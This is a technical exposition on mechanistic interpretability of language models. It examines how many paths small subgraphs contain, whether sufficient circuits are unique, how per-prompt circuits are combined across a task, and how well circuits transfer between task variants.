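### Few edges can still hold many paths

A subgraph with 0.1% of the edges sounds small enough to read path by path, but it may still contain far too many paths. Suppose we keep m heads in each of L layers, along with the residual connections. By our earlier formula, with m in place of the total number of heads, there are

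(1 + m)^L

paths, or (2(1 + m))^L if we also keep the MLPs. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives:

| Heads kept per layer | Paths without MLPs | Paths with MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.9 × 10^48 | 1.7 × 10^58 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7.9 × 10^28 |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.3 × 10^9 |

Keeping one head per layer removes 97% of the heads and leaves about one in 10^39 of the paths through them, which is still more than four billion paths.

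The formula also works for the graph that Kervadec and colleagues use, if m is the number of attention edges we keep into each node. Suppose we keep only the last token's position and, in every layer, one head that reads from that position. Each layer then has four edges: the head, the MLP and two residual connections. The subgraph has 1.8 × 10^19 paths but only 128 edges, about 0.01% of the edges in the full graph for a 50-token passage.

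The number of paths depends on how the edges connect as well as how many there are. A single path through this model uses 64 edges, but paths multiply when they can branch and rejoin at every layer.

If each MLP supplies 10% of its node in the last row of the table, which has only MLPs and residual connections, the strongest path skips every MLP and has 0.9^32, or 3.4%, of the total weight. The 3,400 strongest paths together have half of the weight, and the strongest 233,000 or so have 90%. Those 233,000 are only 0.005% of all the paths, so the weight is highly concentrated in relative terms, but they are still too many for a person to read through. Kervadec and colleagues don't measure the weights of paths, so we can't tell from their results whether a few paths dominate in real models.

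### Redundant layers in factual recall

A small subgraph that reproduces a prediction may also not be the only one that does. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They asked which layers have to process the name before the model can answer "German". They call such a set of layers a path, although each set contains many paths in our sense.

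They first found the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. To do this, they copied the name's internal representation from one layer into all later layers and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On average, this worked from layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. They then searched for layers to skip, jumping as far ahead as possible at each step. The skipped layers received activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so those layers couldn't supply the right answer.

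The resulting paths averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one layer. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to continue into later layers, it found a different path for 80% of prompts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked.

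This suggests that no single layer stores a given fact. However, each alternative appears only when the researchers force the model to skip other layers. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the later layers this way in a normal run. The layer where the alternatives ended also depended on what the researchers put in the skipped layers. When they used the name's own representation from the last layer on the path instead of activations about someone else, the alternatives in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average.

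### Different subgraphs for the same task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for subgraphs that do the same task but share as few edges as possible. They call a subgraph a sheaf if it can do the task with all other edges set to zero. They learned a score for every edge by gradient descent, favouring subgraphs that are accurate and small and whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

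On the task with "Mary" and "John", Chen and colleagues found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name on every prompt, and removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sheaves shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Across eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. Two random sets the size of the names-task sheaves would share about 46 of the graph's 32,491 edges, so the overlap on that task was about twice that expected by chance, though Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance.

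The two sheaves had many more nodes in common, with an overlap of 64%. Most of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each sheaf used around 70% of all nodes, and two random sets that large would overlap by about 54%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly finds that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLPs, even for unrelated tasks.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search until they had 20 sheaves for the names task. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in all 20. Random sets of edges the same size as the sheaves would almost certainly share none, and the 11 shared edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. The sheaves therefore had a small core in common, although Chen and colleagues take so few shared edges as evidence against one.

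### A single path with 87% accuracy

Chen and colleagues found that three of the 11 edges reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. These three form a single path from the embedding through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. This looks like the extreme case of a concentrated contribution, but oddly, Wang and colleagues had classed that head among those that write against the correct name.

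A likely explanation is that removing the other edges changes what the head does. Its queries and keys no longer receive any input, so it attends equally to every token. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, a head that lowers the scores of the names it reads will lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the path gives the correct answer because "John" occurs more often, while in a normal run the same head works against that answer.

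The full model doesn't depend on this path. Removing any one of its three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing two or more lowered it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the larger drop must come from breaking other paths that use the same edges.

The sheaves found earlier rely on the three edges. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from these sheaves, average accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. New searches that weren't allowed to use the edges found no sheaf with an accuracy above 80% on the full task. Chen and colleagues still found accurate sheaves without the three edges when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, and they conclude that none of the edges is indispensable. But separating the prompts makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the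 second in the other. A sheaf can then succeed by position without checking which name occurs twice.

### The argument that alternatives must exist

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why there should be several good subgraphs. It has four steps:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to every logit on every test prompt, apart from a small error. The effect of a subgraph is then the sum of the effects of its edges.
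2. Divide the range of possible values for each logit into small intervals. If there are more subgraphs of a given size than combinations of intervals, at least two subgraphs must fall into the same combination and give almost the same logits.
3. If one combination contains enough subgraphs, they can't all overlap heavily, so two of them must have few edges in common.
4. If both are also close enough to the full model's logits, they make the same predictions as the full model.

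Suppose a graph has 100 edges, each of which changes a logit by at most 1, and we keep 10 edges. There are 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose them. With intervals 0.01 wide, each logit has 2,001 possible intervals. Four logits give 1.6 × 10^13 combinations, which is fewer than the number of subgraphs, so at least two subgraphs must fall in the same interval on every logit. Five logits give 3.2 × 10^16 combinations, which is more than the number of subgraphs, so the argument no longer guarantees a match.

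GPT-2 small has many more subgraphs, about 10^2169 with 1,158 edges. If the intervals are as wide as the largest effect of a single edge, at least two of these subgraphs must match on up to 644 numbers. Those numbers could be the difference between two names' logits on each of 644 prompts, but they are too few to include all 50,257 logits for a single prompt.

The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. The counting argument shows that two subgraphs match each other, but both could give the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues assume that the subgraphs are close to the full model rather than deriving it from the counting. The argument makes alternatives plausible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the experiments.

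### Why the standard of success matters

A correct answer on the names task only requires one logit to be higher than another, so many different circuits can produce it. Chen and colleagues found that stricter standards allow less variation. They compared circuits that another search method, Edge Pruning, found from different random starting points. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to get the names right, and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

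The second experiment by Yavuz suggests how different groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer because their contributions add up. The questions need two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about only the first step, which often changed the preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that one to eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it.

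This was more common when the model was less confident, happening in 13 of 15 cases where the original answer's lead was below 4 logits but only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results. Simply adding up the neurons' effects would also produce this pattern, without any neuron acting as a backup for another. If 12 neurons each reduce the lead by 1 logit, any four can overcome a lead of 3.5, so the 12 contain separate groups that are each large enough. Overcoming a lead of 6.5 takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two.

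Finding different subgraphs also doesn't mean that the model has different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper concludes that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs for the same computation. It did not penalise overlap between circuits. Chen and colleagues did, which pushed their search to find alternatives to any common core, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

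### A few large interactions and many small ones

Yan and colleagues measured concentration in ResNets without choosing a subgraph. They calculated an interaction for every combination of residual blocks, and these interactions add up exactly to the output. ResNet-18 has 255 interactions and ResNet-34 has 65,535, not counting the empty combination.

In ResNet-18, the 64 largest interactions made up 93.6% of the total squared size, and the 128 largest made up 99.7%. Adding up only those 128 gave the full network's prediction for 88% of images, so leaving out the interactions that made up the remaining 0.3% changed the prediction for the other 12%. In ResNet-34, half of the interactions made up 97.9% of the squared size, but the smaller ones still mattered for accurate predictions.

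Squaring makes the contributions look more concentrated than they are. If one interaction has a size of 10 and 100 others have a size of 1, the large one accounts for half of the total squared size but only 9% of the total size. The small ones can also point in the same direction and add up to more than the large one.

Which interactions were largest depended partly on the image, but harder images didn't need more interactions. The correlation between difficulty and the various measures of complexity was never above 0.09. In the language models, less certain predictions did need larger subgraphs, though the two studies measure different things. Choosing interactions by size reproduced the output much better than choosing those with the fewest blocks, so we can't find the main contributions in these networks by looking only at short combinations.

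### What "concentrated" can mean

Contributions can be concentrated in three senses. A small subgraph may be enough to produce the model's answer, there may be only one such subgraph, or a few paths may account for most of the total contribution. The first does not imply the others. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to a logit, and the model gives the right answer whenever the total is above 4.5. Any five edges are enough, so there are 252 such five-edge subgraphs, and all ten edges contribute equally.

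A dominant path usually implies a small sufficient subgraph. If one path contributes 9 and all the others together contribute 1, the edges of that path are enough by themselves, and no subgraph that avoids the path can replace it. This reasoning fails when large contributions cancel, because then even the strongest path may be far from the total.

For language models, there is fairly good evidence that a small subgraph is enough to reproduce the most likely token, but much weaker evidence that one is enough to reproduce the whole distribution. The evidence also suggests that the sufficient subgraph is not unique, at least when the test is a choice between two answers. We don't yet know whether a few paths dominate. To find out, we would have to measure how the weight is divided among the paths in a subgraph like those of Kervadec and colleagues, which can contain more than 10^19 paths even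 with only 128 edges.

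## Routes for one prompt and routes for a whole task

A pruned graph explains the prediction on one prompt, but researchers usually want to know how a model performs a whole task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. They therefore have to combine results from many prompts, which they can do in several ways.

### Combining graphs from many prompts

We can average each edge's score over all prompts and then prune once. Or we can prune each prompt's graph first and then combine the pruned graphs by taking the union (edges in any of the graphs), the intersection (edges in all of them) or the activation frequency (the share of graphs that contain each edge).

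Suppose a model uses edge a on half of the prompts and edge b on the other half. The edge it uses adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and the other adds nothing. A third edge, c, adds 0.4 on every prompt. If we keep the two strongest edges for each prompt, each graph contains c and either a or b. If we first average the scores over all prompts, a and b score 0.5 each and c scores 0.4, so we keep a and b.

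| Method | Edges kept | Share of the 1.4 recovered on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then prune | a, b | 71% |
| Union | a, b, c | 100% |
| Intersection | c | 29% |
| Activation frequency | a 50%, b 50%, c 100% | depends on the cutoff |

Averaging gives a graph that matches none of the prompts and leaves out the only edge they all use. If scores can be positive or negative, averaging can also hide an edge completely. An edge that adds 1 on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average score of zero.

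The frequencies keep more information, but they don't show that a and b never occur together. They would be the same if half of the prompts used both edges and the other half used neither. We also need a cutoff to turn the frequencies into a graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least a share P of the single-prompt circuits, so P = 100% gives the intersection. In our example, P = 50% gives the union. But if 51 of 100 prompts used a and 49 used b, the same cutoff would keep a and drop b.

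The intersection is very strict when there are many prompts. If an edge has a 99.9% chance of appearing in each graph, independently across graphs, it has only a 37% chance of appearing in all of 1,000 graphs. For the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges shared by most kinds of prompt were nearly enough, but in the largest model, the edges shared by all five kinds recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy.

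The union has the opposite problem, especially if we want to read paths from it. Suppose two kinds of prompt go through the same 11 nodes, but at each of the ten steps between nodes, the two kinds use different heads. The union has only 20 edges but 2^10 = 1,024 paths, and the model uses only two of those paths.

### How averaging merges two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created a real version of our example by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a particular box. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B, then measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks:

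| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. It shared 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, while 2% were in neither. A faithful circuit for a set of prompts may therefore combine two mechanisms that the model never uses together.

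### Routes that ordinary text shares

To see which routes are common, Ferrando and Voita scored the components of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. Heads that mostly read from the previous token were among the most important. They put a head in this group if the previous token supplied more than half of its influence in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. Another important group, in the lower layers, moved information from the earlier pieces of a split word to the later ones. These heads mattered only when the current token was a later piece.

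The important components depended more on the current token than on the next one. Function words of the same part of speech had similar patterns of important components, but the patterns for nouns, verbs and other content words mostly did not separate by part of speech. The first full stop in a text was an extreme case. Attention and MLPs added almost nothing to its residual stream except in the first and last few layers, and it played much the same role for later tokens as the special token at the start of the text.

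Ferrando and Voita then compared average importance across code, arithmetic, and text in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that were unimportant for web text became highly important in one of these domains, and these heads differed between code, addition and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but several were active for only one. They found heads for non-English text in general but none for a particular language.

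They also used the OV matrices to work out which tokens some of the specialised heads promote. Heads for code promoted words such as "Xcode" and "iPhone", and heads for non-English text promoted tokens from several languages. This supports specialisation independently of the importance scores. But code and arithmetic contain different tokens from web text, and importance depends strongly on the current token, so some of these heads may respond to particular tokens wherever they occur. The averages can't show whether they do, since an average importance of 0.01 could mean 0.01 on every token or 1 on one token in a hundred.

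Kervadec and colleagues compared the subgraphs for random pairs of Wikipedia passages. When each subgraph kept 0.1% of the edges, about enough to recover the most likely token, the components in two subgraphs had an overlap of about 0.5. This means about half of their combined components were in both, so two subgraphs with the same number of components would share about two thirds of them. The overlap was about 20 standard deviations above chance. In Qwen3-14B, the most common fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the edges selected.

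These figures don't account for token positions. Two passages can use the same head to connect different words, so overlap means that they use similar parts of the model, but not necessarily the same paths. The search also tends to favour MLPs and residual connections on any text, which may raise the overlap.

### Different wordings of the same task

Prompts for a single task can have circuits with almost no edges in common, even though ordinary passages share many components. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, generated from 30 templates, using circuits large enough to keep the average error below 20% of the model's behaviour. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

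Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But 30 templates produced only two clearly separate groups, so there could be far fewer circuits than templates. They also found less separation in small models trained on code. With about 5% of the edges, circuits for different templates overlapped by an average of 0.37 to 0.42 in ordinary models and 0.21 to 0.45 in models trained to have mostly zero weights. Random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03.

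To see whether a circuit from one prompt works on another, Wu and colleagues give one example in detail. The first prompt is "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb has to agree with a noun near the start. The second is "The teachers the parent", where it has to agree with the last word. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.126. That is about 164 shared edges, ten times as many as we would expect by chance. The table shows the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

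| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The −0.224 may mean only that the first circuit failed to help on the second prompt. Wu and colleagues take it as evidence that the circuit pushed the second prompt in the wrong direction, but every edge outside the circuit has its value from a contrast prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit that did nothing would probably give a negative number too, and they don't report that baseline. When run on the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit recovered most of the preference, despite the small overlap.

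The scoring method can also make circuits look less stable than they are. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Suppose the activation rises by 0.2 during the first half of the change in the input, when the gradient is 1, and by 0.8 during the second half, when the gradient is 0. The true effect is 0.2, but the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, which gives 0.2. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts, their method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

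### Testing transfer between variants

Rai and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of content. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit's faithfulness fell short of the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

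| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

At least one direction failed in 93 of the 136 pairs, or 68%. The result looks less severe when each direction is counted separately, since 172 of the 272 transfers worked. Entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task.

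When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may contain everything the other variant requires and more, so the two variants don't necessarily use different mechanisms. In one example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are much better evidence of different mechanisms.

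Edge overlap was a poor guide to these results. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. Overlap was more informative within a single series of variants. In Qwen2.5, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth.

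Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, so that each group gets its own circuit. In our example, this would separate the prompts that use a from those that use b. The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer, the groups mostly matched the variants, and the circuits showed a clear division in four cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the groups were no more informative than random ones overall. They also set the number of groups to the number of variants, which they wouldn't know for an ordinary set of prompts.

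### Different edges with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies only how common the words in its prompts are. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The paper compares circuits for four ranges of word frequency and for a mixture, repeating each search three times with new prompts.

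In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.366, while repeated searches at the same frequency gave 0.385. Frequency itself therefore explained very little of the difference between circuits, and the low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms. In the smallest model, the corresponding figures were 0.763 and 0.795.

The functional test starts from the edges common to all five conditions, adds the edges specific to one condition, and measures the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition where the search found those edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gain on the other conditions was 0.733 and the gain on the original condition was 0.756, an efficiency of 0.97. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for copying and from 0.94 to 0.99 for subject–verb agreement.

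The added edges probably include some that two, three or four conditions share, although the paper describes them as appearing in only one. For copying, the gains equal the full circuit's advantage over the common edges in all five models (0.12, 0.30, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.76), yet in another of the paper's tests, edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. If the added edges do include shared ones, high transfer is less surprising.

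A control experiment shows that the test can detect different mechanisms. It used small transformers trained either to copy from the prompt or to give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six models that clearly used different components for each rule, overlap was 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule and 0.21 between searches for different rules. The transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056, so the edges for one rule didn't help with the other.

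### Components and neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selects the top 10% of units, then builds the task's circuit from those selected for at least half of the prompts. The units are either whole components (heads and MLPs) or single MLP neurons.

To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, the researchers set its units to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. They then subtracted the average drop caused by removing the other tasks' circuits. If removing its own circuit costs a task 60 points and removing another task's circuit costs it 30, the gap is 30 points. With integrated gradients, the results were:

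| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average overlap between different tasks | 0.56 | near zero |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Removing one task's component circuit damaged other tasks about as much as that task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The neuron circuits were far more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. A single prompt's circuit has 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so a recurring share of 3.9% is only around a thousand neurons. Even so, removing the recurring neurons greatly reduced accuracy on most tasks.

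Both results can be true. If one task uses ten neurons in an MLP and another uses ten different neurons in the same MLP, the tasks overlap completely when measured by component and not at all when measured by neuron. Using features instead of neurons as units doesn't seem to solve the problem, since feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between prompts.

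The scoring method also had a large effect. For the same task, the component circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits for different tasks when integrated gradients scored both.

### How far the results conflict

The studies seem to disagree about whether a task has one circuit, but they changed different things and measured different units:

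| Study | What changes | Overlap | Functional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | sentence template | near zero between two groups of edge circuits | one pair of prompts, which worked in one direction |
| Rai and colleagues | wording, difficulty or content | medians of 0.45 to 0.55 for edges | 43 of 136 pairs transfer both ways |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | word frequency | 0.37 to 0.76 for edges in the copying task | added edges transfer at 0.81 to 0.99 |
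| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | the task itself | 0.56 for components, near zero for neurons | specificity gaps of 0.7 and 29.4 points |

Granularity explains why unrelated tasks can appear to share whole components even when the edges or neurons used within one task appear to differ. It also affects functional tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that its common core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 0.85 when the test kept every outgoing edge of the core's components instead of only the selected edges. A test that keeps whole components can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost complete.

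Edge overlap means little without a baseline from repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, like the one for the copying task. The same model can also contain several different subgraphs that give the right answer, as we saw with the names task. This is less likely to explain the near-zero overlap between groups in GPT-2 small, because circuits within each group overlapped substantially. But without transfer tests between the groups, we can't tell how different their mechanisms are.

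The transfer results are more alike than they first appear. Rai and colleagues found that all nine pairs transferred both ways when the task was to complete a repeated sequence, much like the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Using rarer words doesn't change what the model has to do to copy them. Moving an object from first to eighth in a list, or moving the subject of a sentence, may require information to take a different route.

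The two studies also define success differently. Transfer efficiency measures how much some added edges help, while Rai and colleagues compare whole circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Under the stricter test, these results would probably count as transfer in one direction only, despite a transfer efficiency of 0.97.

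There is still good evidence that some changes in wording or position require a different circuit, at least for the names task and entity binding. It's less clear how often this happens. To find out, we would need to repeat each search on the same kind of prompt to see how much overlap to expect, and then test whole circuits on the other prompts.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

We can start from the transcoders' weights, which are the same for every prompt, instead of combining graphs from many prompts. In an attribution graph, the edge from feature s to feature t is a_s, the activity of s, times w(t, s), the effect of s on t per unit of activity. The part of w that goes through attention heads changes with the attention weights. The part that goes directly along the residual stream depends only on the two features' vectors, apart from the normalisation scale, so we can calculate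 it for every pair of features without running a prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues found these global weights useful for studying how their model adds small numbers. But the raw weights are often harder to interpret than a graph for one prompt because features interfere with each other. A residual stream with a few thousand entries has room for only a few thousand perpendicular directions, far fewer than the millions of features in a transcoder. Many unrelated features therefore have partly overlapping vectors, which creates a nonzero weight between them. This weight can be large even if the two features are never active together and the model never uses the connection.

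One way to correct this is to take co-activation into account, by averaging the edge over the places in a sample of text where the target is active:

w(t, s) · E[a_s | t is active]

Suppose feature p has a raw weight of 0.6 to feature t, and feature q has a raw weight of 0.5. Their activities at four token positions are:

| Position | p | q | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
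| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At positions 3 and 4, other features keep t inactive. The raw weights rank p above q, but p is never active when t is, so its corrected weight is zero. Feature q has an average activity of 3 when t is active, which gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. We could also give more weight to positions where t is more active:

w(t, s) · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

This gives 0.5 × (4 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(2 + 1), or about 1.67, for q, and still zero for p.

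The corrected weights depend on the sample of text and, like any average, can merge connections that the model uses on different prompts. They can also miss suppression. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero even though the connection has a strong effect.
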